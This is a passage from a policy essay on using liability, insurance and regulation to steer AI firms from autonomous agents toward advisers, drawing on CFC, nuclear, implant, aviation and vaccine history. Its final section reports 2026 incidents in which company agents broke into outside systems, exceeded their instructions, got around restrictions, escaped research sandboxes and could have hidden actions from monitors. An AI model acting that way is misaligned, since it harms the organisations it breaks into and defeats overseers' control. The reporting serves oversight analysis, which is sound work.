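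Refrigerator makers switched to other gases, and electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water or making them in ways that required no cleaning. The most common new refrigerants, hydrofluorocarbons, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. After 2012, monitoring stations detected new emissions of one CFC despite a global ban on producing it, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public.

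DuPont's behaviour is the part of this history most relevant to AI agents, because it shows that a substitute can exist for years without replacing anything if the first company to switch would lose customers. Regulation solved that problem by making every seller switch. It could solve the same problem for non-agentic AI, provided customers would accept the product once agents were off the market.

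### How much people already used each technology

Collingridge's dilemma implies that a technology becomes harder to stop as more people use it. The case histories allow a rough check.

| Technology | Use at the time of the decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner | None in service | Congress ended it |
| Heritable genome editing | One known experiment | Still no accepted medical use |
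| American biological weapons | Army stocks, not in use | The government destroyed the stocks |
| Italian reactors | Less than 5% of electricity | All closed by 1990 |
| West German reactors | About 30% of electricity | The last closed 37 years after Chernobyl |
| Swedish reactors | About 50% of electricity | Half closed, and the deadline lapsed |
| French reactors | About 70% of electricity | Almost all stayed open |
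| CFCs | More than 800,000 tonnes a year | Industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996 |

The reactors fit the prediction well, but four countries are a small sample and there is at least one exception. Lithuania got about 70 per cent of its electricity from the Ignalina plant, which had the same type of reactor as Chernobyl. It closed the plant in 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union, and then imported much of its power.

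Of these cases, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) least fit the pattern that widely used technologies are hard to halt. People in rich countries used them every day, yet industry replaced them within nine years of the Montreal Protocol, probably because users could still have cold food and working electronics. By contrast, if Sweden had closed all its nuclear reactors, it would have had to replace half of its electricity. The number of people who use a technology therefore seems to matter less than how much they would lose by switching, although the two often rise together, as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

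### Doubts about precedents for AI

Most of the technologies that governments stopped outright offered modest short-term benefits. Biological weapons had doubtful military value, and few couples need embryo editing. AI already earns money, so these cases are limited evidence of whether companies or governments would give up a large and immediate gain. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, want the world to prepare for an international halt that could last decades, but their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt. There is less reason to doubt that a valuable technology can be redirected, because industry replaced CFCs even though they were valuable.

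Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common but disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use them. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without being close, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it doesn't help anyone who cites a nuclear treaty as proof that an AI treaty would work. The review also includes only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so researchers who think the comparison worthless would mostly be missing from it.

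Other specialists prefer different comparisons. Javorsky, in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, argues that American rules on biotechnology suit AI better. RAND examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none is a perfect analogue for AI.

The most practical disagreement is over whether breaches could be detected. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* warns that they would be nearly impossible to find without a whistleblower, because AI has no equivalent of uranium or centrifuges, which are scarce and have few other uses. Heninger replies that the most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Hatz cites a study by Baker that similarly concludes inspections could work if they concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in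 advance. But counting chips would show how much computing a company does, not whether it is training an agent or a system that only answers questions. Chips are therefore a better basis for enforcing a general halt than for redirecting companies away from agents.

Some of the works in Hatz's review cite the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning. The plan would have put an international body in control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it would have preserved the American lead. An agreement to stop developing AI agents now could look similar to China, whose models are some months behind. Developing countries had a comparable complaint about the Montreal Protocol, because they had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave them the ten extra years and, from 1990, money to pay for the change.

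## Studies of liability, and the insurance of AI agents

Liability can deter a company from pursuing a legal technology, because the company must weigh the damages it may owe against what the product earns. Economists have studied this effect in medical implants, small aircraft and vaccines, where the law or the number of lawsuits changed suddenly. They have no similar record to study for AI agents yet, but American insurers have had standard forms for excluding generative AI from their policies since January 2026.

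### How liability changes a company's choice

A company that cares only about money will sell a product if the profit before claims is larger than

chance of harm × damages × chance of being made to pay.

The last factor is usually well below one, because victims may not know who harmed them, may not sue, or may lose. It also depends on the legal rule, because negligence requires a victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes the company pay even if it was careful.

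Suppose an AI company can sell each customer either an agent or an adviser, which makes suggestions for employees to carry out. Before paying claims, the company earns $1,000 a year per customer from the agent and $600 from the adviser. The agent has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing $400,000 of damage. The adviser's chance of causing the same damage is 1 in 1,000, because employees catch most of its mistakes, and the company pays only a tenth of the time, because courts often blame the employee. The adviser's expected liability is 0.001 × $400,000 × 0.1 = $40 a year, which leaves the company $560.

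| Chance that the company has to pay for the agent's harm | Expected liability for the agent | Profit left from the agent | Profit left from the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $800 | $560 |
| 22% | $440 | $560 | $560 |
| 30% | $600 | $400 | $560 |
| 60% | $1,200 | −$200 | $560 |

The company earns more from the adviser than from the agent once the chance of paying for the agent's harm passes 22 per cent, although the agent stays profitable up to 50 per cent. It therefore takes less liability to make a company switch to a substitute than to make it give up a product that has none.

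The company could also make the agent safer. If it spends $150 per customer on a system that requires a person to approve risky actions, and this prevents four-fifths of the harm, expected liability at the 30 per cent level falls from $600 to $120. The agent then earns $730, more than the adviser, so liability would lead the company to supervise the agent more closely.

### Liability and research spending

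In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore studied whether liability encouraged or discouraged innovation among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They compared what firms paid for liability insurance with what they spent on research. At low to moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. For the average firm, liability raised research intensity by 15 per cent.

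The study compares different firms rather than following a change in the law, so research could partly be driving insurance prices rather than the reverse. A firm that does a lot of research sells more untested products, and its insurer may charge more because of them. But Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, cite their earlier study of a change in the law, and its results point in the same direction. When American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to pay for devices that prevent injuries.

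Lawsuits already under way seem to affect product launches more than research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo matched lawsuits against leading medical device firms with the firms' new products. Defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did competitors selling the same category of device. Other categories were unaffected, and the firms patented as much as before. If AI companies responded similarly, lawsuits over agents that make payments might keep several companies from releasing new ones while their research continued.

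### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

The strongest evidence that liability can stop innovation comes from Galasso and Luo's 2019 study of implants. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and so many patients sued that Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the joints and had far more money.

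DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 a lawsuit. Each joint contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material. The "chance of being made to pay" in my formula was close to zero here, so legal costs alone made the business worthless.

DuPont then refused to sell materials for any permanent implants, and other large suppliers followed. About 60 per cent of suppliers surveyed were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

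Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Let 1 be the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material, and let l be the supplier's expected liability on each unit. The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. With no liability, it charges 0.5 and sells to half of the possible buyers. If l is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and sells to a quarter of them. Once l reaches 1, no buyer would pay more than the expected liability, so the supplier leaves the market.

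They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have put inventors off. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. Implant patenting by US firms also fell relative to that by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants probably doesn't explain the decline. Patenting of polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

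Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt. A company that sells access to its language model could be in DuPont's position if a start-up's agent emptied customers' bank accounts. But implant makers paid polymer suppliers only about 0.005 per cent of what other industries paid them, whereas coding agents are a main source of income for the leading AI companies. Those companies are more likely to forbid a few dangerous uses than to stop supplying agents.

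### Small aircraft before and after 1994

American manufacturers shipped 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, a decline they blamed on lawsuits. An industry study cited in FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* put claims and legal defence at $210 million a year by 1986, and manufacturers estimated the cost at $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built. Owners still flew aircraft from the 1930s and 1940s and could sue over defects in them.

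In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna resumed making small piston aircraft. According to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and experts the auditors consulted rated the law as the largest cause of the increase.

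That recovery brought shipments back to only 16 per cent of the 1978 level, so lawsuits probably explain a limited part of the collapse. The GAO's experts also mentioned recessions, the cost of owning an aircraft and declining interest in flying. Prices rose after the law. The average new piston aircraft cost 25 per cent more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation, which is surprising if liability had been adding $70,000 or more to each one.

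The law also changed how people flew. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit as an experiment, since an owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer when an aircraft turns 18, but the aircraft's design stays the same. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003 and found that accidents became less likely once the owner could no longer sue. Pilots flew these aircraft less, especially at night, and more often filed flight plans and wore seat belts. The published version of the study found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

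Customers who bear the losses from an agent's mistakes might likewise check its work more carefully, or use it only for advice. This works only when the person at risk controls the product. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the 1994 law made an exception for people on the ground, who can still sue the manufacturer after a crash. A company is in the same position when someone else's agent attacks its website.

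### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 compensation law

Between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against three makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from four to 73. The average claim grew from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986 only two companies still made the vaccine for the American market, while the polio vaccine and the combined measles vaccine each had one maker. Rising production costs and a small market had also driven companies out. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunised against these diseases and polio.

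Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for it, at first $4.56 for the diphtheria combination and 29 cents for oral polio vaccine. Victims claim from the fund and generally cannot sue the manufacturer over an injury it could not have avoided, though they can still sue over negligence. This removed most of the uncertainty that had made companies leave the market.

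*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compares 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. Four came under the 1986 liability law, and another four gained customers when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay for them. Both policies raised production, but Medicare's effect was three to six times as large. Only Medicare coverage increased clinical trials of new vaccines, although monopoly producers also invested more under the liability law.

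The exact ratio is uncertain because each group had only four vaccines. Still, the result suggests that paying for a product can do more to encourage its development than protecting its makers from lawsuits. A government that wanted companies to develop non-agentic AI might achieve more by buying it than by promising legal protection.

### The cap on nuclear liability

Congress had removed a similar obstacle for nuclear power in 1957. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and a government study that year estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. American insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act, which took effect on 2 September, added $500 million from the government and capped the industry's total liability at the combined $560 million, according to *Senate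 Report 109-99*. Victims of the worst accident in the study would therefore have received about 8 per cent of their property losses.

*The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), says Congress passed the law to ensure that money would be available to victims and to remove a barrier to private companies. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* also says the law's cap on liability encouraged private investment.

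People living near two nuclear plants under construction in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court. *Accidents and Bookies*, a commentary on the case, cites an official forecast that a major accident at even a small plant would cause $1.7 billion of damage, three times the cap. A federal judge ruled the law unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) suggested that the nuclear industry, which was already losing orders, might have collapsed if the Court had struck the law down.

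By then reactor owners were paying for more of the cover themselves. The Supreme Court's opinion, published by Leagle, describes how owners, insurers and the government would have shared the cost of an accident.

| Year | Private insurance | Shared among reactor owners | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
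| Now | $500 million | Most of the rest | None for large reactors | More than $16 billion |

Reactor owners pay their share of the damage only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) explains that the cost of damage beyond what private insurance covers is divided equally among all reactors of at least 100 megawatts. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other reactors. AI companies could form a similar pool, but it would have a few members instead of dozens, so each would have to bear a much larger share.

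The liability cap removed an obstacle to building reactors but could not create demand for them, and orders still collapsed in the 1970s. Even with the cap, owners had strong reasons to avoid accidents, because an accident could destroy their own reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, while insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs. An AI company whose agent breaks into another firm's computers still has its model afterwards, so limiting its liability would remove more of its reason to be careful than the cap did for reactor owners.

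### What insurers will cover

Most companies that use AI have had some insurance against its mistakes because their policies did not mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks are covered in this "silent" way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers once covered cyberattacks the same way, then excluded them from ordinary policies and sold separate cover.

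The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each one excludes. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes only cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes injury and damage from cover for products and completed work. By August, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

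Some insurers have gone further, such as Berkley, whose "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whoever used it. The National Law Review points out that such broad wording can hurt the insurer, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against it.

The ISO forms give companies little reason to choose an adviser over an agent, since both use generative AI. A separate exclusion for agents would change that, and ISO's parent company, Verisk, is considering one. Existing professional insurance may already favour advisers. In the National Law Review's example, an AI system invents a detail in a doctor's notes and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the case is an ordinary malpractice claim. It is less clear that the doctor's policy would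 pay if the system itself entered the prescription.

Companies can buy special AI insurance, but only in small amounts. The insurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against model errors. Specialist insurers told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times in October 2026) that the largest AI companies could owe tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The Munich Re policy would cover at most 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, said that the big companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

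The shortage of insurance has not stopped companies from selling agents. Electricity companies in 1957 could keep burning coal while they waited for Congress, but an AI company that waited would lose customers to its rivals. The largest developers can also pay for moderate losses themselves. Exclusions are more likely to affect their customers, since a hospital or small manufacturer may not want to use an agent without insurance. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to avoid insurers that impose AI exclusions.

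Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. This could make agents more attractive by shifting part of their cost to taxpayers, as the government's $500 million did for reactors. The effect would depend on the conditions the government set. It could require tests in simulations, as specialist insurers often do before they cover a model, or charge more for agents that act without approval.

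### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employees disobeyed orders. An AI agent is not a person in law, so this rule does not apply to it directly. But courts have been unwilling to let companies avoid responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

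That law removes one defence, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers attacks like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The victim's own cyber policy would often pay, because these policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. Recovering the money from the agent's operator is harder. Stewarts thinks proof that an agent went rogue is unlikely to be enough unless the operator also failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack.

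The operator's insurer may also object to paying, because many policies exclude harm that the customer caused deliberately, and an agent's attack can look deliberate even if nobody at the company wanted it. Stewarts argues that companies should start from the position that intent is a human state of mind, but courts have not settled the point.

How many "events" an incident counts as can also decide whether the insurer pays anything. Suppose an operator has $50 million of cover for each event and pays the first $250,000 of each event's losses itself. Its agent breaks into 300 companies, and each loses $200,000, a total of $60 million. If the break-ins count as one event, the insurer pays $50 million. If they count as 300 events, each loss is below $250,000 and the insurer pays nothing.

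### New European rules, and lawsuits in the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that defects cause. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult.

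These rules address the problem of tracing harm, but they leave out much of the harm agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The rules exclude property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A business that loses money because an agent deleted its records or paid the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed separate rules on AI and fault, but withdrew them in 2025.

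Most of the best-known American lawsuits over harm from AI are about what chatbots said to people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over her son's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The worked example above assumed that advisers lead to fewer claims than agents do. If juries make companies pay mainly for what chatbots tell vulnerable people, liability may not push companies away from agents.

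In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI shopping agent that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon says the agent was disguised as an ordinary browser, while Perplexity says the agent acts with the customer's permission. The dispute is about access rather than injury, but it could decide whether website owners can keep agents out.

Bills in Congress would move developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. The RISE Act is written for cases where a qualified person remains responsible for the decision,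 so it suits AI advisers better than autonomous agents.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Ordinary liability works poorly for disasters that would cost more than the responsible company owns. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a company worth $500 billion cannot pay more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm.

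*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. Weil would not require proof of malice or recklessness, and he also favours strict liability and compulsory insurance for the most dangerous systems.

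In the example, the company escapes $950 million of expected cost each year. Suppose the same fault has a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing a smaller accident, with $100 million of damage. To make up the difference, a court would have to add

$950 million ÷ 0.02 = $47.5 billion

to the compensation for that accident. The company could pay this, and the prospect would give it a strong reason to find the fault first or to sell an adviser instead.

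The right penalty depends on a probability that nobody can measure. It is about $4.75 billion if the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, but $475 billion, nearly everything the company has, if the chance is 1 in 1,000. Expert witnesses could honestly disagree by that much, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, a ratio that would limit this one to about $900 million. Ten years earlier, it had upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and most victims of the catastrophes Weil considers would be outside it.

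Harm is easier to trace for some agents than for others. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can keep a record of every action, and a court can demand it. If a user downloads a model and runs it privately, there may be no record and no way to tell whose model it was. Weil's proposal also works only if smaller accidents happen before the large one. If a fault stayed hidden until it caused a catastrophe, no one could take the company to court in time to prevent it.

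Compulsory insurance would take effect before any accident, because a company would need cover before it could sell an agent. A law requiring $10 billion of cover would amount to a moratorium on agents, since no insurer now sells that much. Legislators would then face the choice Congress faced over nuclear power in 1957, between leaving the technology uninsurable and having the government carry part of the risk.

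## What AI companies did after the agent incidents of 2026

An AI company can respond to a new kind of harm by stopping a training run the same day, whereas courts and insurers can take years. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By December OpenAI and Anthropic had paused or postponed some of their work. Their later actions are the most direct evidence so far on whether accidents can turn companies away from agents.

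### The incidents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility for it on 21 July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases that other companies then found. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a security test. In September Google said its Gemini model had done the same to three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

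On 25 September OpenAI said that agents searching US federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*. The agencies said no private information had leaked. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

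OpenAI had described the underlying behaviour in a July post about a model built to work for long periods. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it. Customers pay for persistence because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle can't finish a long task. That makes persistence harder to remove than a plain defect, such as a faulty valve in a reactor. A company can train the model to respect limits, build stronger barriers around it, or stop making persistent models.

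### Pauses and delays

The table shows the main responses up to early December.

| Response | Trigger | Scope | Length | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold on 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
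| Anthropic's halted evaluations | Break-ins at three organisations | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent in training gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Training restarted on 1 October without internet access |
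| OpenAI's shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | One model, due for release in October | Open-ended | The earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed in use |
| Anthropic's postponed training | No incident, by its own account | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | More staff on safety, with current models still on sale |

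On 18 August, OpenAI explained the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it had stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave them time to test the barriers and extend the monitoring.

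Under the new monitoring system, software inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine what the model did and why. If those systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, computing power that used to do 120 units of work would then do 100. Over a year, that loss of one-sixth equals two months' work, more than the 25 days that OpenAI's two training pauses lasted in total. OpenAI can buy more chips to make up the loss, but it will have to keep paying for them. The monitoring rules apply mainly to models that use tools, so they make agents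 more expensive to develop than systems that only answer questions.

The September pause is harder to date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a wire story, dates the trigger to 2 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) covers a report in which OpenAI gave the date as 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably a misprint. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also points to 20 September. But the Los Angeles Times says OpenAI decided on the halt hours after its 25 September disclosure. OpenAI may have stopped the affected training run first and the rest a few days later, in which case the full pause lasted less than a week.

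Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. In some cases they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It then barred internet access while training frontier models. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

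Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step. But he called them "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. OpenAI's second pause, a few weeks later, fits his description. The company chose when to stop and which safeguards would be enough to restart, and said it expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

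### Calls for a slower pace

Many people inside the companies wanted to be able to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and it said each was under intense pressure not to do so alone. It focused on the risk of AI that speeds up AI research, so the Hugging Face attack probably does not explain why so many people signed.

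In September, Amodei (2026) cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally willing to exceed its instructions, might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreements with countries such as China.

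However, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His argument for slowing down also assumes that companies will keep their agents. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models could not yet act coherently in the world and researchers could have learned little from them about controlling agents. Today's models can act coherently, and he wants another year or two to learn from them. This supports delaying stronger agents while continuing to build and study the present ones.

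Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk also supported a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The delay may have been a larger sacrifice than a short pause, though a company can put off a share sale for several reasons.

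In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everyone, because it keeps its lead. But Anthropic risked part of that lead in November, when it postponed its work without a commitment from its rivals.

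### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of data. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The delay is therefore weak evidence that accidents change what companies do, unless the summer's incidents had already raised the standard Anthropic set for itself.

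Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of American models' lead over Chinese ones, which ChinaTalk estimates at six to seven months. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue during the delay. Amodei says these will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

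The delay slows Anthropic, but the company may still advance faster than it did in 2025. METR had recently estimated, from internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the year's other 46 working weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

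The more lasting changes may be in how Anthropic uses its staff and models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to safety. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new model for research on making AI more capable for the first 14 days after training. If it trained four models a year, this rule would apply for 56 days, though its researchers could presumably use the previous model during that time. The rule limits one important use of agents but does not affect agents sold to customers.

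Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's price can move for many reasons, but this rise does not support the idea that shareholders will punish a company for a short delay. They might react differently if it gave up a product.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not get ahead, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could do so safely. The blogger thezvi, who follows the industry closely, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages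 others to race by racing itself. Amodei's answer is that a leading company also spreads good safety practices, because rivals copy whatever helps it recruit. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

### A limit on prediction

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits of their own. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose that AI should not become too much more intelligent than people, and that developers should prove their safeguards work before passing each of a series of thresholds. They say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is the position of a company that holds back alone in the race game. Evaluators inside each company could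 help by letting rivals check on one another.

The thresholds would rest partly on a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on 22 November. A language model works through a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

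L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

The perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

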